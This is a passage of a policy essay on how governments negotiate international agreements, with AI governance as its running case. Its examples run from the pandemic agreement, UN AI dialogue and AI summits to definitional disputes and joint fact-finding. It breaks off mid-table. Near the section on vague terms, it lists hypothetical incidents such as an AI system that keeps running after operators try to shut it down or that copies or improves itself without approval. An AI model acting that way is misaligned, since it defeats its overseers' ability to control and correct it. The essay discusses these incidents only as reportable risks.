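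The two-stage design differs from the Vienna Convention in when governments can sign. They could sign the ozone convention at once, before anyone had written a protocol. In the resolution adopting the pandemic agreement, published by WHO (2025), governments decided that nobody could sign until the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, had adopted the annex. Even then, the treaty will enter into force only after 60 ratifications.

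This condition protects developing countries. Without it, richer countries could have brought the rest of the treaty into force, including its duties to prevent and detect outbreaks, and then lost interest in sharing vaccines. But it also means a deadlock over one subject delays the rest of the treaty. By early December 2026, more than 18 months after the treaty was adopted, no state had been able to sign it.

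The annex was first due at the Assembly of May 2026. On 1 May WHO (2026) announced that the members needed more time, and the Assembly gave them another year. The main division set developing and emerging economies against several industrial countries, including EU members (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). Developing countries wanted companies to sign binding contracts when they received pathogens or data (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHA79*).

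When the ninth round opened on 2 November, Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group and three other countries, called access and benefit-sharing "two inseparable pillars". The group also wanted to discuss a system in which countries or regions would keep the samples and data themselves, and give a manufacturer access only after it accepted their terms and signed a contract with WHO to share the benefits. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) also reports Pakistan's reply to the view that manufacturers may get genetic sequences anyway. Pakistan said that finding data somewhere was different from timely, lawful and traceable access. The dispute affects the bargaining because a company that can find the data elsewhere has less reason to promise vaccines in return for it.

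After the two-week round, negotiators reported considerable progress but no agreement, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). They planned further rounds for January, February and March 2027. The target for finalizing the annex is the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

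The two choices of order worked against each other here. Negotiators had separated pathogens, the hardest issue, from the rest of the package. By the time talks on the annex began, governments had already settled the articles on prevention, finance and technology transfer, so they could not offer concessions on those subjects in exchange for concessions on pathogens. They had little left to trade outside the annex itself. The threat of having no treaty remains, but it worries some governments less than others. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that a few delegations saw no reason to rush in September, given the stakes.

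### The UN: from a compact to a dialogue

The UN's work on AI has also moved from the general to the specific, but in smaller steps. In September 2024 world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital cooperation. In it they decided to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but did not settle how either would work. An advisory body appointed by the secretary-general had proposed two such institutions.

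From January 2025, delegates in New York negotiated the terms. Two co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, wrote a "zero draft" and revised it after each round of comments, as a chair does with a rolling text. The first revision was the most open to outsiders. It proposed an independent committee to help choose the panel's members and a dialogue in which companies and campaigners could take part fully, according to *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), an account by the human rights group Global Partners Digital. The second revision gave governments more control over appointments and limited outsiders to one segment of the plenary.

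This was still not enough for the Group of 77 and China, who said in June that they could not support the draft. They wanted governments to have the leading role and the new institutions to help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws. The third revision, of 24 June, made some concessions to them. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists the changes. UN agencies were to contribute actively to capacity-building, and open-source software, open data and open AI models became subjects for the dialogue. No more than two panel members could share a nationality. The draft also limited both bodies to non-military AI, removing a subject on which the major powers would have resisted hardest.

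The General Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025, as resolution 79/325. The co-facilitators had been able to settle a dispute about who would run the institutions and whom they would serve, partly because the text imposed no duties on any government's AI industry. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that not all countries supported the dialogue. On 24 September, the day before its launch, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any centralised international control of AI.

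The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, said the process had drawn about 2,200 participants from more than 100 countries, according to Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). But governments had designed it to exchange views and evidence, not to negotiate a text. The UN also gave it no new money from its regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions, according to Camelli and de Mooij's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

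Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University, want the dialogue to lead to something closer to the ozone sequence. They propose a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single framework with six annexes. One annex would set common methods for testing advanced models, another would cover access to computing power, and a third would help countries recognise one another's documentation. The dialogue's first meeting would set the agenda, and governments would prepare the content before the second meeting, in New York in May 2027.

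The plan's main attraction is that six annexes would give governments plenty to trade. A country that wants computing power could accept common tests in return. The difficulty is that governments have postponed the duties on AI without yet giving anyone a mandate to negotiate them. When they postponed the duties on CFCs in 1985, they assigned someone to negotiate them by a deadline. The June draft came closest to doing this for AI, by calling for co-facilitators to prepare a separate resolution on AI governance before a 2027 review of the Compact. Such a resolution would not be binding, but it could supply the mandate.

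People who attended a follow-up meeting in Geneva on 8 July wanted to use the months before the next dialogue to move from discussion "to mechanisms and outcomes", according to the Global Network Initiative.

### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Outside the UN, governments have held a series of AI summits, each with a different host. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited a limited number of countries and concentrated on severe risks from the most advanced models. The table shows who signed the main texts.

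| Summit | Main texts | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration | 10 countries and the EU, including the United States |
| | Ministers' statement on severe risks | 27 countries and the EU, without China |
| | Safety commitments by companies | 16 companies, including one from China |
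| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Declaration on the impact of AI | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China |

Of the summits in the series, Seoul came closest to setting specific duties. The companies promised to publish frameworks stating the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. The ministers said they would work on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, in France. This was a sensible second step after Bletchley's general warning.

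Governments did not agree on such thresholds in Paris. The French hosts had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened it to include jobs, culture, energy use and public-interest AI. JD Vance, the American vice-president, warned in his speech against excessive regulation. The British government said the summit's declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address the harder questions about national security. The agenda in New Delhi centred on development and access, and the United States signed again, but that declaration was voluntary and general.

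Over four summits the number of signatories roughly tripled while the content became vaguer. The ozone talks, by contrast, began with few signatories and added stricter duties later. One reason for the difference is that the summits have no treaty or secretariat to keep unfinished work on the agenda. Each host chooses a theme, so when the theme changed, nobody was responsible for the thresholds that ministers had mentioned in Seoul. Parties to the Montreal Protocol must meet regularly and review the controls at least every four years.

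*The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) argued after the Seoul summit that governments had to move from symbolic gestures to enforceable commitments. They have not done so, but the summits did give the United States and China a text that both could sign, and in Seoul companies made promises that no government had been able to require. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027. It could ask ministers to report on what they promised in Seoul, which would take little effort and test whether the summits can build on their own results.

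### Whether the technology outruns the talks

The usual objection to leaving duties for later is that AI changes too fast. By the time governments negotiate those duties, the models they were worried about would be obsolete, and the new ones might be beyond the reach of any rule they have in mind. According to Brookings, the capacity of AI systems to carry out tasks has been doubling every four to seven months. As a rough test of the objection, the table shows how far capacity would grow at that rate during several diplomatic steps. The last two rows use examples from outside AI to show what would happen if AI talks took as long.

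| Step | Months | Growth if capacity doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact to the UN resolution | 11 | 3 times | 7 times |
| UN resolution to the Geneva dialogue | 10 | 3 times | 6 times |
| Bletchley summit to New Delhi summit | 28 | 16 times | 128 times |
| Pandemic agreement to the annex's current deadline | 24 | 11 times | 64 times |
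| Vienna Convention to Montreal Protocol | 30 | 20 times | 181 times |

Between the Compact and the Geneva dialogue, the length of the tasks AI systems could handle would have grown 8 to 38 times. In that time, governments added only a panel and a two-day meeting. A system that can work ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as harmful. But even the Montreal Protocol, usually the model of quick diplomacy, would be slow compared with the pace of AI.

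So the objection is strong against the steps governments have taken so far, but weaker against the framework method itself. Detailed rules written at Bletchley in 2023 would have described the models of 2023, and governments would probably still be ratifying them. The speed of the technology is a reason to put the details where the parties can change them quickly. The ozone parties did this with limits they could tighten without ratification, and they used periodic scientific assessments to decide when to tighten them.

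Being able to revise controls quickly helps only once some controls exist. Ozone negotiators could go two and a half years without any because the damage built up over decades and the ozone layer could recover. An AI accident might do most of its damage within a few days, and governments cannot count on a warning as clear as the Antarctic ozone hole. Delay also changes what the parties want. CFC producers became easier to persuade over time because of the prospect of new products, but a country with a growing lead in AI may become harder to persuade, unless an accident frightens it.

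Governments can limit the harm from delay by applying some duties before the treaty is complete. When they adopted the pandemic agreement, they urged one another to follow its relevant provisions voluntarily if a pandemic began before it entered into force. States can also apply a treaty provisionally while ratification continues, as they did with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the world's main trade agreement, from 1948 until the WTO replaced it. A duty to warn other states promptly about serious AI incidents would suit early application, because states could begin exchanging warnings long before they agreed on testing or limits.

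The New York dialogue in May 2027 is the last one the General Assembly has mandated. To extend the process, governments will have to write a new mandate, which could set one subject for negotiation and a date for finishing it, as the ozone negotiators did in 1985. Incident warnings are a plausible subject, since the United States and China have already accepted the idea between themselves. A second mandate only to exchange views would delay the first binding duty by at least another year. At the rates Brookings gives, AI capacity would grow between three and eight times in a year.

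## When the definitions are disputed

A duty to warn other states about serious AI incidents needs some account of what counts as serious. Governments often cannot agree on a definition, because it determines who has to do what. They can still conclude an agreement in four ways: listing the acts they object to and leaving the general term undefined, defining a thing by its purpose, borrowing a definition that another body has negotiated, or choosing wording that each side can read in its own way.

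### Listing acts: terrorism

In 1937 the League of Nations produced a convention that defined terrorism in general terms. Only India ratified it, and it never entered into force. Governments later wrote separate treaties for specific kinds of attack. The Hague Convention of 1970 makes it an offence to seize an aircraft in flight by force or threat, and a state that finds a suspect on its territory must extradite them or pass the case to its own prosecutors. The convention does not use the word "terrorism", so a government that sympathised with a hijacker's cause could still agree that nobody should seize airliners. Later treaties covered hostage-taking, bombings and attacks on ships, and the UN now counts 19 such instruments.

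The 1999 convention on financing terrorism forbids raising money for any act that is an offence under nine earlier treaties, listed in an annex. A state can declare that it is excluding any of these treaties it has not joined. The convention also forbids raising money for any other act intended to kill or seriously injure civilians in order to intimidate a population or compel a government. That comes close to a general definition of terrorism, and nearly every state has accepted it.

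A comprehensive convention on terrorism, which India proposed in 1996, has still not been adopted. Delegates had settled most of its articles by 2002, but members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation want an exception for people fighting foreign occupation, and many other governments refuse. Each side has particular conflicts in mind, above all the one between Israel and the Palestinians. The dispute is therefore partly about interests, and better drafting has not resolved it.

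A list covers only what its drafters thought of. Hijackers used airliners as weapons in September 2001, but governments did not make that a specific offence until a 2010 treaty, which entered into force in 2018. This left only a narrow gap in the law because hijacking was already a crime, but a list of dangerous uses of AI would need a much quicker way of adding entries.

### Defining by purpose: chemical weapons

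The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. This rule can cover chlorine, which disinfects drinking water but which armies used to kill soldiers in 1915. A list of banned chemicals would have to either outlaw chlorine or ignore it. Although inspectors cannot see what someone intends, they can check quantities and containers, and a waterworks would have no reason to store chlorine in artillery shells.

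The convention has lists too, but they determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection, not what counts as a weapon. This mattered in 2018, when attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a nerve agent that was not on the lists. The agent was still a chemical weapon because its users had no permitted purpose. The parties added its chemical family to the lists the following year.

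Governments can still argue about which purposes are acceptable. The convention permits chemicals for law enforcement but does not define "law enforcement". In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding more than 800 people, and over 120 hostages died. The parties disagreed for years about whether the convention allowed this. In 2021 they voted, with Russia opposed, that law enforcement does not include spraying people with drugs that act on the central nervous system.

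A purpose test would suit the misuse of AI better than the loss of control over it, since nobody intends to lose control. It would also be hard to check, because the same model can help to design a medicine or a poison, and files are so easy to copy that an inspector couldn't look for a suspicious quantity. The group on autonomous weapons chose a capability test for a similar reason.

### Borrowing: the OECD's definition of an AI system

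The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, included a definition of an AI system in its 2019 AI principles. It adopted a new one on 8 November 2023, which CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence* quotes in full. Under the new definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions, advice, forecasts or "content", which includes text and images. The word "infers" is important because it separates such systems from programs that only follow rules written by people. The 2019 version did not mention content, and chatbots had made that omission obvious by 2023.

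The Council of Europe copied the OECD's new definition almost exactly into its AI treaty, and the EU's AI Act uses a close variant. Copying it saved the treaty's negotiators a long argument, because the United States, Canada, Japan and most EU countries had just approved the definition at the OECD and had little reason to reopen it. Companies also wanted the same wording everywhere.

But the OECD wrote its definition for voluntary principles, where a wide definition places little burden on anyone. Its memorandum (OECD, 2024) aims to state what counts as an AI system "for purposes of the recommendation". In a law, the same words decide who has to pay for compliance, so the European Commission had to issue guidelines on the AI Act's version. The guidelines exclude, for example, a chess program that relies on fixed rules of thumb. The Council of Europe later drew on the treaty, the OECD's memorandum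 and the EU guidelines for a "working definition" in a handbook, *AI Systems*.

If the OECD revises its definition again, a treaty that borrowed the old wording will keep it until the parties amend the treaty. China, which is not an OECD member, would also have to accept a text that it had no vote on.

### Wording with two readings: UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics

Diplomats call deliberately open wording "constructive ambiguity". UNESCO used a good deal of it in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its 193 member states adopted in November 2021. Kaushik (2022) notes in *UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* that the recommendation gives no single definition of AI, on the grounds that any definition would have to change with the technology.

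In *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence*, Natorski (2024) used governments' written positions and recorded debates to study how they reached agreement. Their preferences ranged from liberal, which favoured universal rights and international cooperation, to "sovereignist", which left AI to each state. He identifies two kinds of compromise. In "structural normative hybridity", the text as a whole combines principles from rival outlooks, so each government can find some of its own. In "situated normative ambiguity", delegates debating a particular passage settle on words that have more than one meaning.

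UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021), the official record of the negotiations, contains examples of both. Iran obtained a preamble paragraph on the UN Charter and a mention of the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development. Russia obtained the words "on a voluntary basis". The majority kept the precedence of human rights and the protection of whistle-blowers, which Russia and Iran had questioned. This is hybridity, which works much like a trade of concessions, except that governments exchange text instead of money or access.

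The best example of ambiguity concerns AI itself. Delegates disagreed about whether the recommendation covered technical systems or "socio-technical" ones, which include the people and institutions around the software. For example, if a hospital's program works as designed but its doctors trust it too much, that is clearly a problem with the AI system only under the wider reading. In June 2021 the delegates deleted the word "technical" and left "AI systems". According to the record, this covers the broadest range of systems, but a government cannot tell from the remaining words which reading is right.

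Some delegations accepted a phrase and put their own reading of it on record. Iran agreed to a "multi-stakeholder approach" to data protection on the understanding that the term was used as in a 2005 UN text on the internet, which reserves authority over public policy to states. Singapore objected that a sentence on sharing code or datasets did not specify who they should be shared with. Both statements went into the report, and the sentences were not changed.

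The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, also needed firm rules to get through the work. Twenty-four independent experts had written the first draft, and governments covered only a small part of it in five days of talks in April 2021. He had persuaded them to discuss only substantive amendments that were important to their countries. In the online consultations that followed, they dealt with more than 300 amendments in a little over 40 hours, or about eight minutes each. When Iran and Russia proposed new amendments after the deadline, he refused to open a discussion and recorded their concerns instead. Many delegates withdrew amendments that had attracted no support.

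Natorski describes Iran and Russia as having consistently tried to obstruct the talks, yet neither stopped the recommendation. One reason is that refusing would have gained them little. The 2019 mandate, which UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021) cites in its preamble, had established that the result would be a recommendation. Governments can accept an ambiguous sentence when no court will enforce it. The United States had already left UNESCO and attended the talks only as an observer.

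### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. Because the negotiators had borrowed their definition of AI, they argued mainly about whose AI the treaty would cover. Hoxtell (2025) describes the talks in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, drawing on seven interviews, including some with government negotiators and representatives of companies and campaign groups.

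A preparatory committee studied the idea from 2019 and recommended a binding treaty. A new committee began work in 2022, before the EU had finished its AI Act. The EU did not want a treaty that contradicted the act, and the European Commission had no mandate to negotiate for the EU's 27 members. Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they received one in November 2022, and serious negotiation began only the following spring. This annoyed other delegations, but they could hardly go on without more than half of the organisation's members. Because of the delay, the Commission also had a nearly complete law to defend when it arrived, while American negotiators had no comprehensive law to guide them.

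Negotiators next had to choose between stricter terms and wider ratification. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, explains that the more rigid a human rights treaty is, the fewer states tend to ratify it. The Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, chose wider ratification. They gave up little by doing so, because the AI Act would bind them to stricter rules anyway. The United States, Canada, Japan and Britain also wanted a flexible text. Campaign groups warned that the result would be a declaration of principles with little force.

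Those groups had seats in the plenary but not in the drafting group, which only states could attend. Natorski reports that the United States asked for closed meetings because it did not want to disclose states' positions publicly. According to Hoxtell, the Commission at first preferred open drafting but gave way when some EU members sided with the United States and the United Kingdom. Officials said that leaks were complicating the talks. The drafting group's papers were confidential, so campaigners could not consult their own members about them, and they had little time to comment on the drafts they did receive. The Council of Europe counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry as "actively involved", which seems to overstate their role. They did help to secure a duty to assess the effects of AI on human rights, and they won some language in the explanatory report. The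 second gain is smaller because the report is expressly not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024).

The longest dispute was about private companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover them unless a state opted out. The United States wanted to exclude them unless a state opted in, and Canada, Japan and Britain agreed. A government could keep its companies outside the rules under either system, but the Commission's would require it to exempt them openly from a human rights treaty. Congress had also passed no legislation that would let American negotiators make promises about companies, other than those working for public agencies.

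The two sides swapped positions on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The EU's members regard national security as a matter for each country, and the Commission had no mandate to include it.

In principle the two disputes could have been settled together, with the United States accepting rules for companies and the EU accepting rules for security agencies. But neither delegation had the authority to make its concession, so the treaty became weaker on both subjects. It covers public bodies and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party must address the risks but may choose whether to apply the treaty's own rules or take "other appropriate measures", and must declare its choice. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect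 their national security, although those activities must respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence at all.

The committee finished the text in March 2024, and the treaty opened for signature on 5 September. States have so far handled the choice on companies differently, as their declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database show (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Norway says it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, and the EU says it will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine promises other appropriate measures but names none, and its wording largely repeats the treaty's. Anyone who wants to know what the treaty requires of a company therefore has to read both the declarations and the national laws behind them.

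By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, but only the EU had ratified it. The European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member of the Council, and it acts for all 27 of its member states, so the three will probably have to come from the Council's 19 members outside the EU, 15 of which have signed.

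The choice of breadth has therefore produced signatures but not yet a treaty in force. The concession on companies was meant largely to win over the United States, which signed on the first day. Lamont doubted in March 2024 that the Senate would approve any major new human rights treaty, and Hoxtell thinks ratification is highly unlikely under Trump. The EU might have considered earlier whether the United States would ratify after signing. But the flexible text also made it easier for Britain, Canada and Japan to sign, and any of them could still ratify. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us*, suggests that the exemptions may foreshadow trouble for similar efforts at the UN. That seems right, since the countries negotiating this treaty were mostly friendly democracies and did not include China or Russia.

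### "Frontier model" and "superintelligence"

Negotiators on AI risk could apply any of the four methods to the two terms that cause them the most trouble. The table gives invented or existing wording for each.

| Method | "Frontier model" | "Superintelligence" |
|---|---|---|
| List acts | Releasing an untested model for anyone to download | Letting a system copy or improve itself without human approval |
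| Define by purpose | Models that someone adapts to design weapons | Projects that aim to surpass people at every mental task |
| Borrow | The description in the Bletchley declaration of 2023 | A researchers' definition |
| Leave open | "The most advanced AI systems" | "Super intelligence" in the American text, "AI" in the Chinese one |

Negotiators could borrow the Bletchley description of a "frontier model", which the United States, China and the EU all accepted, but it is tied to the date it was written. It covers general-purpose models that match or exceed "today's most advanced models". Since it dates from November 2023, a literal reading would include many ordinary products by the end of 2026. More recent laws set thresholds by the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks above 10²⁵ operations, while California's 2025 law sets the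 threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold but below California's, so governments would argue about which law to borrow from, and each would know which of its companies the choice affected.

A purpose test would work poorly for superintelligence, because one laboratory could escape the rule by rewriting its mission statement and another might build such a system without meaning to. Listing the regulated acts is more promising. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks", but the main prohibition in its draft treaty is on training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would also place runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under supervision. Inspectors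 would therefore not have to decide whether a machine is superintelligent.

A limit on computation covers much more than superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the computation the limit would allow, and nobody thinks it is superintelligent. Scher and colleagues accept this because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. A government that considers the danger remote will not accept it, and changing the definition won't change that government's mind.

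### When vagueness only moves the dispute

Loosely defined terms do little harm in a statement of aims, because nobody has to act on the statement. They can also work in a binding treaty if the parties trust a court or committee to interpret them. Once the Council of Europe's treaty enters into force, a conference of the parties will be able to discuss questions of interpretation, but national judges will face some of these questions sooner.

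Vague terms cause trouble when a duty depends on them and each government interprets them alone. Less than three weeks after the attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council agreed to order all states to make terrorist acts serious crimes, without defining terrorism. That left governments to settle the definition in their own laws, and some wrote definitions broad enough to cover peaceful opponents. By the time the Council described the acts it meant, three years later, many of those laws were already in force.

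The US-China channel for AI incidents could have the same weakness if its duties depended on the term "super intelligence", which can mean all AI or only machines that do not yet exist. The two governments would discover that they read the term differently during an emergency, when one side had stayed silent and the other suspected bad faith.

A short list would prevent most of that. The two governments could name perhaps five events that always require a warning, such as the theft of an advanced model or a system that keeps running after its operators try to shut it down. They could also add "any other incident that the reporting state considers serious". The open phrase would do no harm there, because it would only lead to extra warnings, and neither side could use it to excuse failing to report one of the five.

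## When the facts are disputed

Two governments can agree on which AI incidents to report and still disagree about how likely the worst ones are. Each usually relies on its own experts and dismisses the other's. In joint fact-finding, the parties agree on an inquiry's questions, experts and methods before anyone knows the answers.

### From the question to the answer

The parties start by choosing a question that evidence can answer. "Can this model, with these tools, break into a copy of this power company's network?" is a much better question than "Is advanced AI safe?", because the answer to the second depends on how much risk a person will tolerate. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty whose limits would loosen once a council of experts judged the danger low enough. A government might reject the council's verdict because it worried more about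 unemployment than the experts did, or because it would tolerate more or less risk than they would. One alternative Finke discusses is to ask the council narrower technical questions.

Next the parties choose the experts. Each government can nominate some and object to others, or they can all accept an institution that none of them controls. The experts settle their methods before they see any results, since otherwise each government will judge a method by whether it likes the answer. The experts all work from the same data. If they still disagree, they set out both views and say what evidence would decide between them. They leave governments to decide what to do about the findings.

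In the earlier example, countries A and B were considering a $100 million testing programme to prevent an accident that would cost them $3.25 billion between them. A put the yearly chance of the accident at 4% and B at 1%. The programme is worth its cost if the chance is above about 3.1% (100 ÷ 3,250). If a joint inquiry found 3.5%, testing would be worth about $114 million to the two countries, and they could bargain over how to split the cost. If it found 2%, testing would be worth only $65 million, and A would have to accept that the programme it favoured was not worth the money. Both governments can work this out in advance, so a government that does not want to pay has a motive to dispute the choice of experts or the method. It is harder to do that convincingly after agreeing to both.

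### Detecting nuclear tests

In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, that experts study how to detect violations of a ban on nuclear tests. Scientists from four Western and four Soviet-bloc countries met in Geneva on 1 July. They went through the methods of detection one at a time, including sound waves, radioactive debris and the tremors from underground explosions. On 21 August they agreed on a report that described a network of about 170 land posts and ten ships, with inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The next day Eisenhower offered to negotiate a ban.

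Underground testing was the weak point. The experts' figures for it relied heavily on one small American explosion in 1957. The United States held more underground tests in October 1958, and they proved harder to tell apart from earthquakes than the experts had assumed. In January 1959 American officials announced that the network could reliably identify explosions only down to about 20 kilotons, not the 5 estimated in Geneva. Soviet officials suspected a political manoeuvre and refused for months to discuss the new data. When the scientists met again late that year, they could not agree and issued separate statements.

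The Geneva experts had left no procedure for revising their findings, so new evidence looked like bad faith. They had also concluded that a "workable and effective" control system was feasible. But whether a system is effective enough depends on how much risk of cheating a government will accept, and that was not for seismologists to decide. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests with its own instruments, but left underground tests legal.

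Sweden proposed a more modest group in 1976. Seismologists from both blocs were to design a system for exchanging earthquake data, but not to judge whether it would be good enough to police a test ban. That restriction helped the group survive. It kept meeting in Geneva through the 1980s, when the United States was refusing to negotiate a full ban, and in 1984 it ran a trial of the system with 37 countries. When governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996, they based the seismic part of its monitoring network largely on the group's design. The network has since detected all six of North Korea's announced tests.

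The treaty has never entered into force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, partly because senators still had doubts about verification after twenty years of joint work.

### A mining model that both sides could question

At the Law of the Sea conference, governments disagreed about what companies should pay to mine the deep seabed. Nobody had yet mined it commercially, so nobody knew how profitable mining would be. According to Fisher and Ury's *Getting to Yes*, India, speaking for developing countries, proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States proposed no initial fee.

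Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built a computer model of a mining project's costs and revenues. Some delegates distrusted it because it was American. But the researchers had not built it for the American delegation, and delegates could question them about their assumptions and ask them to test different proposals. Quaker and Methodist groups helped arrange meetings for this away from the conference.

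The Indian delegate saw from the model that companies would have to pay the fee about five years before they earned anything. If a company needs a return of 15% a year, $60 million paid five years early costs it as much as $121 million paid when mining starts. India agreed to reconsider. The American delegates, who had got most of their information from mining companies, learned that a project could afford some initial fee, and they changed their position too.

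Negotiators can also use a model of this kind to find trades. Suppose the company paid $100 million when mining started, and nothing before. If it discounts future payments at 15% a year, that would be worth $50 million today, so it would prefer this to the $60 million fee. Governments that discount future income at 5% would value the same payment at $78 million, so they would prefer it too. The conference eventually let companies choose between a royalty and a smaller royalty combined with a share of profits.

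Some of the agreed facts turned out to be wrong. Metal prices fell in the 1980s, commercial mining did not begin as expected, and the 1994 agreement replaced most of the financial terms. An inquiry can help governments reach a deal even if its forecast is wrong, but they then need a way to change the deal.

### Who controls the findings: ozone and climate

Expert panels advise the parties to the Montreal Protocol. One panel assesses the state of the ozone layer, another the effects of its loss, and a third the cost and availability of substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Many members of the third panel and its committees have worked for companies that made or used those chemicals. This is a conflict of interest, but these members knew whether a factory could clean circuit boards without CFCs. An engineer from one company could also contradict a rival's claim that no substitute existed.

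The Montreal Protocol's assessment panels give governments options without choosing between them, and governments do not edit the reports. The scientists also have evidence, such as air samples, that no company or government can withhold. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the protocol had banned, had been rising for several years, although governments were reporting almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China as a major source. China tightened enforcement, and emissions fell.

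The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), created in 1988, gives governments much more control. Scientists write its long reports, but government delegates approve the short summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus and with the scientists present. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a sentence saying that people were affecting the climate. Delegates argued about the adjective before settling on the phrase "discernible human influence".

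*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls this summary the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem". Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist and IPCC author, complained in 2014 that governments had deleted nearly three quarters of the text in one section on international cooperation, because each removed whatever made it uncomfortable. The scientists can reject sentences that contradict their chapters, but they cannot force governments to keep true sentences that those governments find awkward.

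Defenders reply that a government which has approved a finding cannot easily dispute it later. The evidence for this is mixed. Governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming in October 2018, but two months later, at the UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" it. In Glasgow in 2021, however, all the parties accepted a text that repeated one of the report's main figures, a 45% cut in carbon dioxide emissions from 2010 levels by 2030. Approval did not oblige any government to make the cut, but it gave negotiators a figure that was hard to dismiss as one side's propaganda.

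### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Scientists can agree that a danger exists without knowing how close it is. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how this uncertainty affects cooperation in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten. Each player received €31 and could buy up to twenty chips, ten at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, a "catastrophe" cost every player €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and made pledges, but neither was binding.

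Some groups knew both the threshold and the loss. Others were given only a range for the loss (€10 to €20), for the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or for both. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little harm, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain.

The players' incentives explain why. Suppose a group will reach exactly 150 chips if one player buys a final €1 chip. Holding back saves that player €1 but costs €15.05, so buying is clearly better, even if the loss might be as low as €10. But if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one chip changes the chance of catastrophe by only about 1%. Holding back then costs about €0.20 on average and still saves €1. Every player has the same reason to hold back, so the group fails.

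Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, narrowed the range. The last column of the table gives their results as reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025). The middle column is calculated using the arithmetic above, assuming the group's total is already within the range.

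| Threshold, in chips | Average cost of holding back one €1 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
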